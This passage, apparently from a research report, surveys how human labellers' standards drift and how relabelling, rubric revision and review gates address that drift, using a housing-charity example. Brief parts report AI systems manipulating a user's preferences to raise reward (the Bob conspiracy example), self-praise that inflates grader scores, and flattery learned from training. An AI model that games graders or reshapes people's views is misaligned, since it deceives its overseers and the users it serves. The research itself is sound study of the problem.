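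A rising error rate in the models suggests that these participants' standards changed, because noisy answers alone should have produced a high but steady rate from the beginning. However, participants who became more careless with each session could produce the same pattern. Two weeks is also too short to show what happens between March and November.

### Labels from people under strain

An adviser's standard can also change for reasons the adviser would reject. After months of reading about evictions, an adviser might start to prefer replies that comfort the tenant at length and delay the practical advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this kind of change, which they call a rater state shift. They focus on lasting stress and distress that many labellers may share because they work under the same conditions.

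If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of reply in those labels by δ, it raises the overall preference for that kind by f × δ. In one example, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% and produces a score difference of about 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, even that difference would multiply the odds of the favoured reply over the other by about 3.3.

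Hiring more people doesn't average out this bias, because the strained labels are all biased in the same direction. Shared conditions also make the bias harder to measure. In groups of n labellers whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, each label is worth only 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) of an independent one. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labellers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and say nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare model outputs.

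Most of the records that could settle the matter are missing. Preference datasets often include the time of each choice and sometimes a reliable identifier for the labeller, but they usually don't record what else the labeller had been reading, how long they had been working, when they took breaks, their workload or what support they had.

The audit therefore relies on proxies. Researchers could estimate session length from timestamps and count the distressing questions a labeller had recently seen. They could then check whether preferences drift with either measure, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and rubric. If they find no such drift, the hypothesis looks weaker.

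Outsiders can't do this without the companies' data, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe the signs that strain might leave in a finished model. They predict replies that validate the user immediately and unconditionally, echo the user's emotions and are slow to suggest a next step, but mainly when the user is distressed. A model simply trained to be warm should be about as warm when a user asks for a fact as when a user is distressed.

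Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions but haven't tested any of them yet. Their proposed pilot would collect five replies to each of 200 prompts from three versions of one openly available model. It would show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strained labellers caused that style. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and it's unclear how many people who compare model replies work in similar conditions.

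The possibility is still a reason to be careful about giving older labels less weight. If the adviser's most recent labels come from the most exhausting months, favoring them would make the reward model worse.

### Which standard to train towards

Choosing between old and new labels is harder when the system helped change the adviser's standard. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask whether the verdict that counts should then be the person's verdict at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

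They extend the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in a state s, the person is in a cognitive state θ, and the system takes an action a. The cognitive state covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. The probability of what comes next is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. The person's reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on their cognitive state, and the same step can be good under one θ and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

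In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, two exposures total zero and three total +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The original Bob would have wanted the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so.

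Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's value to the person at that moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The value of every step to the person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so any influence that works is allowed |
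| Initial reward | The value of every step to the person at the start | Holds people to views they may have good reason to abandon |
| Natural shifts reward | Value according to the views the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that the person's views develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
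| Myopic reward | The value of the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Value according to one reward function that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on doing nothing that every reward function the person could have accepts | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

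Sticking to the initial reward function doesn't even guarantee that the system won't change people's views. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wish will make him a poet, which changes his view of that life, and will then keep him a poet.

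A reward model that the charity trained in March and still uses in November comes closest to initial reward. Retraining it on the adviser's latest labels moves it towards final reward. Carroll and colleagues also place standard training on human comparisons there, because people judge each output after they have seen it. If the drafts have taught the adviser to like flattery, the retrained model rewards it, while the March model's scores are unaffected by the change. That looks right in this case, but the March model's scores would also be unaffected by the adviser's decision to require the name of the rule.

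The mathematics is the same in both cases, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. If the same numbers described an assistant that coaxes Bob into exercise he comes to love, the influence might seem welcome. Their examples are also tiny, with invented ratings and reward functions that the system's designers already know. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that failure is common. Several of the objectives also require someone to say what the person would have wanted without the system. The charity can get a rough idea of this from the colleague who read plainer drafts.

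Later work only partly answers the question. Son and colleagues prioritise people's present preferences, but note that a model trained this way and never updated will serve future users according to their past preferences. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on why a preference changed. Favouring recent labels makes sense if the person has thought more about the matter, while methods that tolerate noise make sense if the person was tired. They recommend also asking people for their reasons to find out which applies.

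Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how a system influences a person's preferences over time, rather than choose one moment's preferences as the target. They also object to treating preferences as a single thing, because a person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of who they are and long-held values can conflict. Their requirement that changes be well grounded in knowledge would rule out Bob's conversion, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. It helps less with the adviser who has grown used to flattering drafts, since someone can prefer a warm reply without believing anything false. Someone would have to decide whether flattery counts as manipulation when nobody intended it and training produced it because people liked it.

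## When relabelling and rubric revision help

Suppose the housing charity has 1,000 stored replies from March, 800 of them passes, and the adviser has since decided that every reply must name the rule it relies on. The charity can bring the labels up to date in three ways:

| Repair | What the adviser has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | Reread all 1,000 replies | Slow, and the standard may move again on the way |
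| Relabel only what the change affects | Define the change, then reread the unclear cases | Misses changes the adviser hasn't noticed |
| Revise the rubric and have a model regrade | Check the new rubric against some fresh verdicts | The rubric may not match what the adviser wants |

Rereading every reply would take about 67 hours at four minutes each, but it can reveal changes the adviser has never put into words.

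### Relabelling only what a change affects

The new criterion is a requirement, so it can't turn any of the 200 old fails into passes:

March: pass = accurate AND polite

November: pass = accurate AND polite AND names the rule

An inaccurate reply fails both versions, whether or not it names a rule. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, turns this observation into a general method. A program compares the old and new definitions condition by condition. It then uses a record of which conditions decided each old verdict to sort the stored cases into three groups:

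- cases whose verdict can't change, which keep their labels
- cases that the program can decide by applying the new definition
- unclear cases, from which it picks some for people to label

Changing a threshold affects even fewer cases. If a bank lowers its threshold for flagging payments as suspicious from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between the two amounts need a new label.

At the charity, a text search could sort most of the replies. Suppose it finds the name of a housing law in 450 of the 800 passes and no reference to any law in 250. The adviser then has to check only the other 100, which contain phrases such as "your tenancy agreement covers this", and decide whether those count. Judging only the new criterion might take a minute per reply, so the job would take less than two hours instead of 67.

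Lamaakal tested the method on simulated mobile payments, US census records, network traffic and citations between research papers, changing the definitions in known ways. On average the method reprocessed 14.7% of the records. Updating the labels and the model that predicts them took 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch. The updated model was 92.3% accurate and the retrained one 92.8%.

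The method missed some labels that should have changed. It provably misses none if the history of how each old verdict was reached is complete, but in the tests it recovered only 94.6% of the affected cases. About 10.8% of the records were affected, so a collection of 10,000 would keep roughly 58 wrong labels. The true number could be higher or lower, because the recovery measure must reflect more than which records were chosen for reprocessing. A random 14.7% of the records scored 71.1% on the same measure, although a random sample that size should contain only about 14.7% of the affected cases.

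In those main results, no case went to a person. In a separate test with unclear cases, Lamaakal used a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. With extra labels from cases that the change had made unclear, the model scored 78.6% after one label and 89.2% after 32. With 32 labels chosen at random, it scored 83.5%.

Updating the labels saves little when a change affects nearly every record. With 90% of the records affected, the update took almost as much work as relabelling them all. The method also relies on a record of past decisions, which the charity lacks because it didn't record reasons with its labels. This doesn't matter when the adviser adds a requirement, but if the adviser stopped requiring politeness, the charity couldn't tell which of the 200 fails were only for rudeness, and the adviser would have to reread all of them. Structured labelling, in which people sort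 items into named groups, would preserve some of those reasons.

Selective relabelling also needs someone to state how the definition has changed. An adviser who has grown used to flattering drafts has no new definition to give the program. Replies that the adviser failed by mistake when tired keep their wrong labels too.

### Adding criteria while a model trains

In the third repair, a model grades the stored replies again under a revised rubric. Some developers also have a model revise the rubric during training, because the policy's outputs change and may start to score well in ways the rubric's writers didn't foresee. One known example is self-praise, where an answer includes a line such as "The following advice is the most relevant" and the grading model scores the answer as if that were true.

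Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for such problems as they arise. They start with questions for which people have written rubrics, with 10 criteria on average for general questions and 18 for scientific ones. Each training step then works like this:

1. The current policy answers a question, and so does a comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. This produces eight pairs of answers.
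2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria and gives each a weight. Its instructions tell it to base every criterion on one of the two answers, and to separate helpful answers from ones "gaming the system".
3. A model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each answer yes or no on the old and new criteria together.
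5. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of all the positive weights. The policy then trains on these rewards.

In one example, someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, so both score 9/9. The first adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the second adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. If o3-mini adds two 3-point criteria, one for saying that the reaction is specific and one for leaving out irrelevant detail, the first answer scores 15/15 and the second 9/15, so the policy learns to prefer the first.

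Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume the true standard is a weighted sum of criteria, some missing from the rubric. The error in each training step is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the argument only works for criteria that belong to the true standard. If o3-mini adds a criterion that the overseer doesn't hold, this adds a new error to the reward.

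They tested the method on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. These are the results for the version that compares the policy with its previous step:

| Test | Before training | Fixed rubrics written by a model | Fixed rubrics written by people | People's rubrics plus new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 30.0% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| The same, adjusted for answer length | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
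| Arena-Hard, share of comparisons won | 50.0% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions answered correctly | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| New general questions, score on people's rubrics | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |

The largest gain over people's fixed rubrics, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 when adjusted for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. The last row is the most useful because the rubrics in that test contained none of the new criteria. The policy still did better on them, so the additions didn't pull it away from what people had asked for.

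### Replacing criteria that every output meets

A criterion can also stop being useful because the policy has learned to meet it. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts by comparing eight scripts for the same request and rewarding those that scored above the group's average. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, that criterion raises every score equally and so has no effect on training.

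RARE replaces up to three such criteria at a time. GPT-5.4 compares the eight scripts for remaining differences in quality and writes new criteria. A second model then rescores the same scripts. The rest of the rubric stays, including criteria that every script fails, since those may describe something the policy still has to learn.

In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained every element the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained what had happened. One script got full marks because its final reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

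Fixed rubrics averaged 71.98 out of 100. RARE reached 75.80 when the new criteria described flaws to avoid, and 73.96 when they described qualities to aim for. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and gave the final scores, so some of the gain may come from training the policy to suit GPT-5.4. But a small blind comparison by five computer science PhD students supports the result. Across 60 pairs of scripts, most raters preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other in 13, and the remaining nine were ties or unresolved.

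A criterion that every output meets may still matter to the overseer. If all the housing replies give the correct notice period, a developer could drop that criterion from the reward, but the policy might later get worse at meeting it without losing any reward. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements. The charity should keep the criterion in its tests anyway, because the adviser still cares about it.

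### Whose standard the new criteria express

In both methods, a model proposes the new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues keep the criteria that people wrote, but Tian and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write both the first rubrics and their replacements, so no person's standard enters their reward directly. Both methods may improve the policy by its developers' original standard, but they can't detect that the adviser has changed their mind, because they use no input from the adviser after training begins.

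When criteria are written from the policy's own outputs, revision also "risks drifting toward what the policy already does", as Fan and Yoon (2026) warn in *MetaRubric*. They trained models on medical questions and found that graders often gave credit for things an answer didn't contain. For example, one criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, but a grader gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

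Fan and Yoon's method revises a criterion to make it clearer, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", but doesn't allow the revision to change what is required. It accepts a revision only if grading then agrees more closely with a reference panel on answers set aside for checking, and a separate review confirms that the requirement is unchanged. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the method revised 45% of the criteria at least once. Keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered the final score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 3.17 points, from 13.02, though they trained each version only once.

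This protects the physicians' original standard, which is right if they still hold it. It would not help the charity, because its adviser wants to add a requirement.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the overseer instead, using the comments that reviewers write in the margins of drafts. A comment such as "which rule?" gives a model much more information than a fail does. The model writes a rubric to explain the comments, uses it to predict what a reviewer would say about particular passages, and compares its predictions with the real comments. It then revises the criteria that led to wrong predictions.

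Another model scored the predictions from 0 to 10. The average over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after revision, so most of the gain came from having any rubric based on the comments. Only two of the tasks used comments from real reviewing. For the other seven, Yoshida and colleagues had a model generate the drafts and then created comments from known rubrics. They also treat the reviewers' criteria as fixed, so if the charity combined the adviser's comments from March and November, the model would try to fit one rubric to two standards.

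### When a model reviews a rubric by itself

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people repeatedly ask a model, rather than the overseer, to check a rubric for gaps and unclear wording.

In their main task, a software agent inspects an organisation's cloud computing accounts and reports security problems. The researchers invented 12 sets of accounts, planted two problems in each, and wrote 108 reports, 36 correct and 72 flawed. A model then graded each report using a rubric of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass every check. Some of the flawed reports left out a real weakness that the researchers had added to the accounts without telling the rubric's author. These reports test whether a rubric can catch an omission that its author didn't foresee.

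A rubric written by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, mostly because it required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem. Three rounds of self-review left the figure at 5.6%. A loop in which the model wrote its own test reports didn't change it either, because the model wrote them to the same mistaken standard. In every round, the grader gave the verdict the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports.

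The researchers then showed Opus 36 reports labelled pass or fail, from four of the 12 sets of accounts. After one revision, the rubric passed between 80.6% and 83.3% of the correct reports and still caught every flawed report it had caught before. Opus had inferred from the labels that advice on repairs was optional. It also added an open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness.

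Asgari and colleagues told Opus that security analysts had labelled these 36 reports, but the researchers had labelled them themselves. They knew which reports were flawed because they had planted the flaws. The result therefore shows what a few correct labels can do, whereas real analysts would make mistakes and disagree with each other.

Next they had three Claude models review rubrics for four rounds without any labels. One starting point was a rubric that a researcher had written by hand. It passed 97.2% of the correct reports, but caught none of the unforeseen omissions. The other was the rubric revised from labels, which caught all of those omissions. These are the results after self-review:

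| Reviewer | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed (97.2% at the start) | Rubric revised from labels: unforeseen omissions caught (100% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, keeping the same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging checks | 97.2% or higher | 100% |

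The hand-written rubric became too strict, mainly because the models added requirements to give advice on repairs. The other rubric lost the open-ended check that came from the labels. Opus deleted it as "vague". Sonnet replaced it with a list of known weaknesses. Haiku kept it but, for several sets of accounts, added that there were no further weaknesses to find.

Adding a reasonable-looking check can make a rubric much worse if outputs must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. When the researchers kept the same checks but let reports fail one and still pass, the share of correct reports that passed Opus's original rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

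This also helps explain why new criteria worked better for Rezaei and colleagues. Their reward gives partial credit, so an answer that misses one unnecessary criterion can still score well. Training also compares answers to the same question, so a criterion that all of them miss lowers every score equally. A rubric with an unnecessary criterion could still be useful for training, but it would badly understate how many replies the charity could send.

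Self-review did similar damage on two datasets with real human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains answers based on source documents. For both, annotators had marked which texts were faithful to their sources. Opus reviewed the revised rubrics for two rounds:

| Faithful texts passed | Opus's first rubric | After revision from human labels | After two rounds of self-review |
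|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | 72.5% | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| RAGTruth | 42.9% | 71.4% | 48.2% |

The reviewed rubrics also caught about five more unfaithful texts in every hundred, but that doesn't make up for the roughly 20 faithful ones they newly rejected. The RAGTruth labels showed that annotators tolerated small slips in minor details. In the first round of review, Opus removed the rubric's allowance for these slips on the grounds that they were unfaithful.

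A charity might not notice that its rubric rejects good replies if most of its test cases are bad ones. Opus's original rubric for the security reports caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but rejected nearly every good one. On a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, it would still be about 89% accurate. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend separately reporting the share of good outputs passed and the share of bad outputs caught.

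### Credit and blame for each check

To find out which checks are useful, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed output equally among the k checks it failed, so each check gets a share of 1/k. The share counts as credit if the output was labelled bad, and as blame if it was labelled good.

The equal division comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the people who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when we add the first of the k failing checks. Each failing check has a 1/k chance of being first.

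In their worked example, adapted here to the charity, the rubric covers whether a reply is accurate, names the rule, is polite and includes a phone number.

| Reply | Adviser's label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Accurate | 1 credit |
| 2 | Bad | Accurate, names the rule | ½ credit each |
| 3 | Bad | Names the rule, polite, phone number | ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Good | Phone number | 1 blame |
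| 5 | Good | None | – |

The accuracy check has 1.5 credits, the rule check about 0.83, and the other two a third of a credit each. The credits add up to 3, the number of bad replies caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of good replies wrongly failed.

Only the accuracy check catches reply 1, so the charity must keep that check. Deleting the phone number check would let reply 4 pass without losing any catches. The charity could also delete either the rule check or the politeness check without changing a verdict. But deleting both, along with the phone number check, would let reply 3 pass, so the charity has to recalculate the shares after each deletion.

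A check can also get no credit merely because none of the labelled replies has the fault it looks for. If none of the five replies had been rude, the politeness check would have looked useless.

Self-review led to nearly the opposite of the changes these numbers support. Across the 12 series of revisions to the security rubrics, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two had any blame.

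### Deciding which edits to accept

Asgari and colleagues tried four ways of screening a model's edits, which they call gates. They scored each gate on eight sets of accounts, where the hand-written rubric initially passed 95.8% of correct reports and the rubric revised from labels caught every unforeseen omission:

| Gate | What it blocks | Lowest share of correct reports passed, hand-written rubric | Lowest share of unforeseen omissions caught, rubric revised from labels |
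|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision, if it does noticeably worse on labelled reports | 70.8% | 100% |
| Provenance | Edits to checks that came from people or labels, and new checks that fail over half of all reports | 83.3% | 100% |
| Credit and blame | Deleting a check that alone catches a flaw, adding a check with any blame, and rewrites that do either kind of harm | 83.3% | 25% |
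| Credit and blame plus provenance | Anything that either of those two gates blocks | 91.7% | 100% |

The regression test blocked every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it let through a revision that changed no verdicts on the labelled reports but made the rubric much too strict elsewhere. Credit and blame couldn't protect the open-ended check, because each set of accounts had only one report with an unforeseen omission. The researchers hid that report's label when deciding its verdict, which left no evidence that the check was needed.

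The combined gate worked best, but it failed in one of the ten series. Sonnet had rewritten the open-ended check so heavily that the program treated it as new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On human-labelled data, the combined gate kept RAGTruth's figure at 71.4%. On SummEdits it recovered only about half of the loss, reaching 68.6%, because much of the information from the labels was in clauses within longer checks, and freezing whole checks only partly protected those clauses.

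A gate on rewrites mostly stops a rubric from getting worse. In one RAGTruth series, the credit-and-blame method accepted only useful rewrites and raised the share of faithful answers passed to 85.7%, but that result was unusual. Freezing a check would also keep it in the rubric after the overseer had stopped wanting it.

The study has other limits. Its main task is synthetic. Claude models did all the revising and grading and wrote every rubric except the hand-written one, so other models might drift in other directions. Some results depend on 8 to 12 reports, and most series ran only once. Even so, the fall from 97.2% to 5.6% is far too large to be due to chance, and the same kind of drift appeared on both human-labelled datasets.

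The models' additions may not have been wrong. Many security teams would welcome advice on repairs, and the additions count as errors here because the researchers had decided that a report could pass without it. A housing adviser might see a model suggest naming the rule and agree that every reply should do so. Only the overseer can decide whether to adopt a criterion that a model proposes.

### Labels from an overseer who is still changing

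In these studies, repairing a standard worked when new information came from outside the model. Lamaakal had an exact statement of the new definition. Asgari and colleagues had labels that contradicted the model's criteria for a good report, whereas self-review and model-written tests only repeated those criteria.

The information also has to be recent. Suppose the charity uses its March labels to calculate credit and blame, and someone proposes a check for whether a reply names the rule. The check fails the notice reply, which was labelled good in March, so the check gets blame and the gate rejects it. With fresh labels, the same check would get credit for catching a bad reply. The charity may not need many new labels, since 36 were enough for the security reports, but the new labels have to include the faults that matter. Asgari and colleagues suggest at least two labelled examples of each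 rare fault in each setting.

None of these studies followed an overseer whose standard was changing. The labels on the security reports followed one fixed rule, and the two human-labelled datasets were already complete. Lamaakal changed the definitions, but in distinct steps with known dates. The adviser's requirement, by contrast, emerged while the adviser was labelling.

Fresh labels could be inconsistent if the standard changes during relabelling. Suppose the adviser labels 36 new replies and decides after the eighteenth that replies must name the rule. Two similar replies that don't name the rule could then have opposite labels, one from before the change and one from after. A model inferring the standard from these labels might treat naming the rule as optional, or attribute the labels to some irrelevant difference between the replies. The adviser could reduce this risk by rereading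 the first 18 replies with the new requirement in mind before anyone uses their labels.

Researchers could test how much revising a rubric helps by having overseers label a batch of outputs every month, with some hidden repeats to measure noise. After each batch, a model would revise the rubric using the new labels, and the researchers would compare how well the old and revised rubrics predicted the same overseer's verdicts the following month. If the revised rubric did no better than the old one, a charity would do better to regularly ask the adviser about a few replies than to pay for one large relabelling.

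## How relabelling can entrench an early framing

An early framing is entrenched when it survives later rounds of judgement because of how people run those rounds, rather than because anyone reconsidered it and kept it. For example, an adviser who relabels old replies may repeat the earlier verdicts because they were on the screen, or because the charity asked only about replies on which the old and new standards agree. The charity may then conclude that the standard has held up. An entrenched standard can still be good, but the new labels are not evidence that it is.

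### Staying consistent with earlier grades

Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers grade outputs. One admitted to giving two outputs a bad grade only to match earlier grades, despite not thinking either was bad. The researchers describe this as "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment".

This evidence is unusually direct because the participant reported both the grade they gave and the one they believed in. But it consists of only two grades from one person, who mentioned them because the study asked people to think aloud. Had they graded in silence, the two would have looked like ordinary bad grades. The study therefore can't show how often people do this.

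The same participant was one of the two who wanted to relax the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. So a person can change their mind about a standard and still feel bound by their old grades, though Shankar and colleagues don't say whether the two grades involved that rule.

Wanting consistency is reasonable, because contradictory labels confuse anyone who uses them. The housing adviser can remove a contradiction by changing the old label, as people could in the study. If a tool locks each label on submission, the adviser must either contradict the old standard or keep applying it.

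### Defending a choice someone else switched

People may also accept a recorded verdict as their own when it isn't. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many then explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

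In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether preference labellers would report that their choices had been swapped. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and justified half of their choices in writing. For four of the pairs each worker had to justify, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as the one they had selected. The workers reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

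Language models sorted the written reasons by which answer they referred to, and Wu's team checked the results:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer on the screen | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

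People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of the swaps. In another third, they seem to have written from memory of their real choice, and some may have noticed the swap without reporting it. Swaps were also hard to spot because the page showed only one answer, without its identifying letter. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

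The workers did not report 91% of the swaps. If a charity's screen wrongly shows an adviser "you approved this reply in March", the adviser may well not object either. The result matters more for relabelling than as an error rate for preference labels, which it isn't, because the workers made their choices before the swap.

Wu didn't ask participants to choose again, so the study doesn't show whether the adviser would carry the false verdict into new labels. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

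Wu also trained reward models with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy on held-back comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest did far more damage than reversing the 30% that were clearest. If old verdicts mainly influence close calls, their effect on a reward model could therefore be serious but hard to see in the usual accuracy figure.

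### Starting from an arbitrary number

An early judgement can also affect later ones through anchoring, in which a number that someone has just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, which suggests that their prices were sensible relative to each other even though the overall level was arbitrary.

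In later experiments, researchers asked people how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. In one, 44 students priced three different noises, considering a suggested payment before each. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 cents for the others. For the last noise, the rising group asked for 45 cents on average after considering 90, while the falling group asked for 63 after considering 10. The first suggestion still had more influence than the latest one, even though it had come with a different noise.

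The order in which people met the noises mattered too. Ninety students priced the same noise at three lengths, starting with either the shortest or the longest:

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, so each set of prices looks reasonable by itself. A reader has to compare the two sets to see that the starting point raised or lowered all the prices.

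Students also ranked the noise among other nuisances, such as missing a bus, by how annoying it was, and neither the anchor nor the order changed its rank. This suggests that anchoring affects scores and pass marks more than comparisons, much as a threshold shift does. But it can also affect how people trade one thing against another. In a further experiment, people chose between a nasty drink and the noise. To avoid the drink, they would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise if their first question had mentioned one minute of it, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three. An adviser's early choices between a curt, accurate reply and a warm, mistaken one might fix the weights given to accuracy and warmth in the same way.

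Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to the abstract that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, also questioned the original findings after running their own version of the experiment. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and the economists had misread them as a failure. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the effects as robust in the classic tasks but the evidence on preferences as inconsistent.

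Pooling the studies helps to explain the disagreement. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on many kinds of numerical judgement. On average, people who saw a high number gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who saw a low one. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the number was random. Maniadis co-wrote a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices, which found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. That effect was also stronger when the number wasn't random.

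Unlike a random number, a verdict from March came from a competent person who had read the same reply, so the adviser has some reason to follow it. Old verdicts may therefore influence people more than social security numbers do, but that influence is also harder to call a mistake. None of these experiments tested this, because they used prices and estimates rather than people's own earlier labels.

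### Suggested labels

Some labelling tools show a model's answer and ask a person to confirm or correct it. If the charity trained that model on March labels, the adviser would be correcting answers based on the March standard.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted, while a control group saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

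| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't remove the effect.

These figures give a rough idea of how much drift a suggestion could hide. Groups of workers rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels without help but only 13% to 19% when they could see the suggestions, so roughly seven or eight out of ten rejections disappeared. Suppose the housing adviser would now fail 30 of 100 replies that passed in March. If the old verdicts influenced the adviser as much as the suggestions influenced these workers, only about eight of the 30 would be marked as fails.

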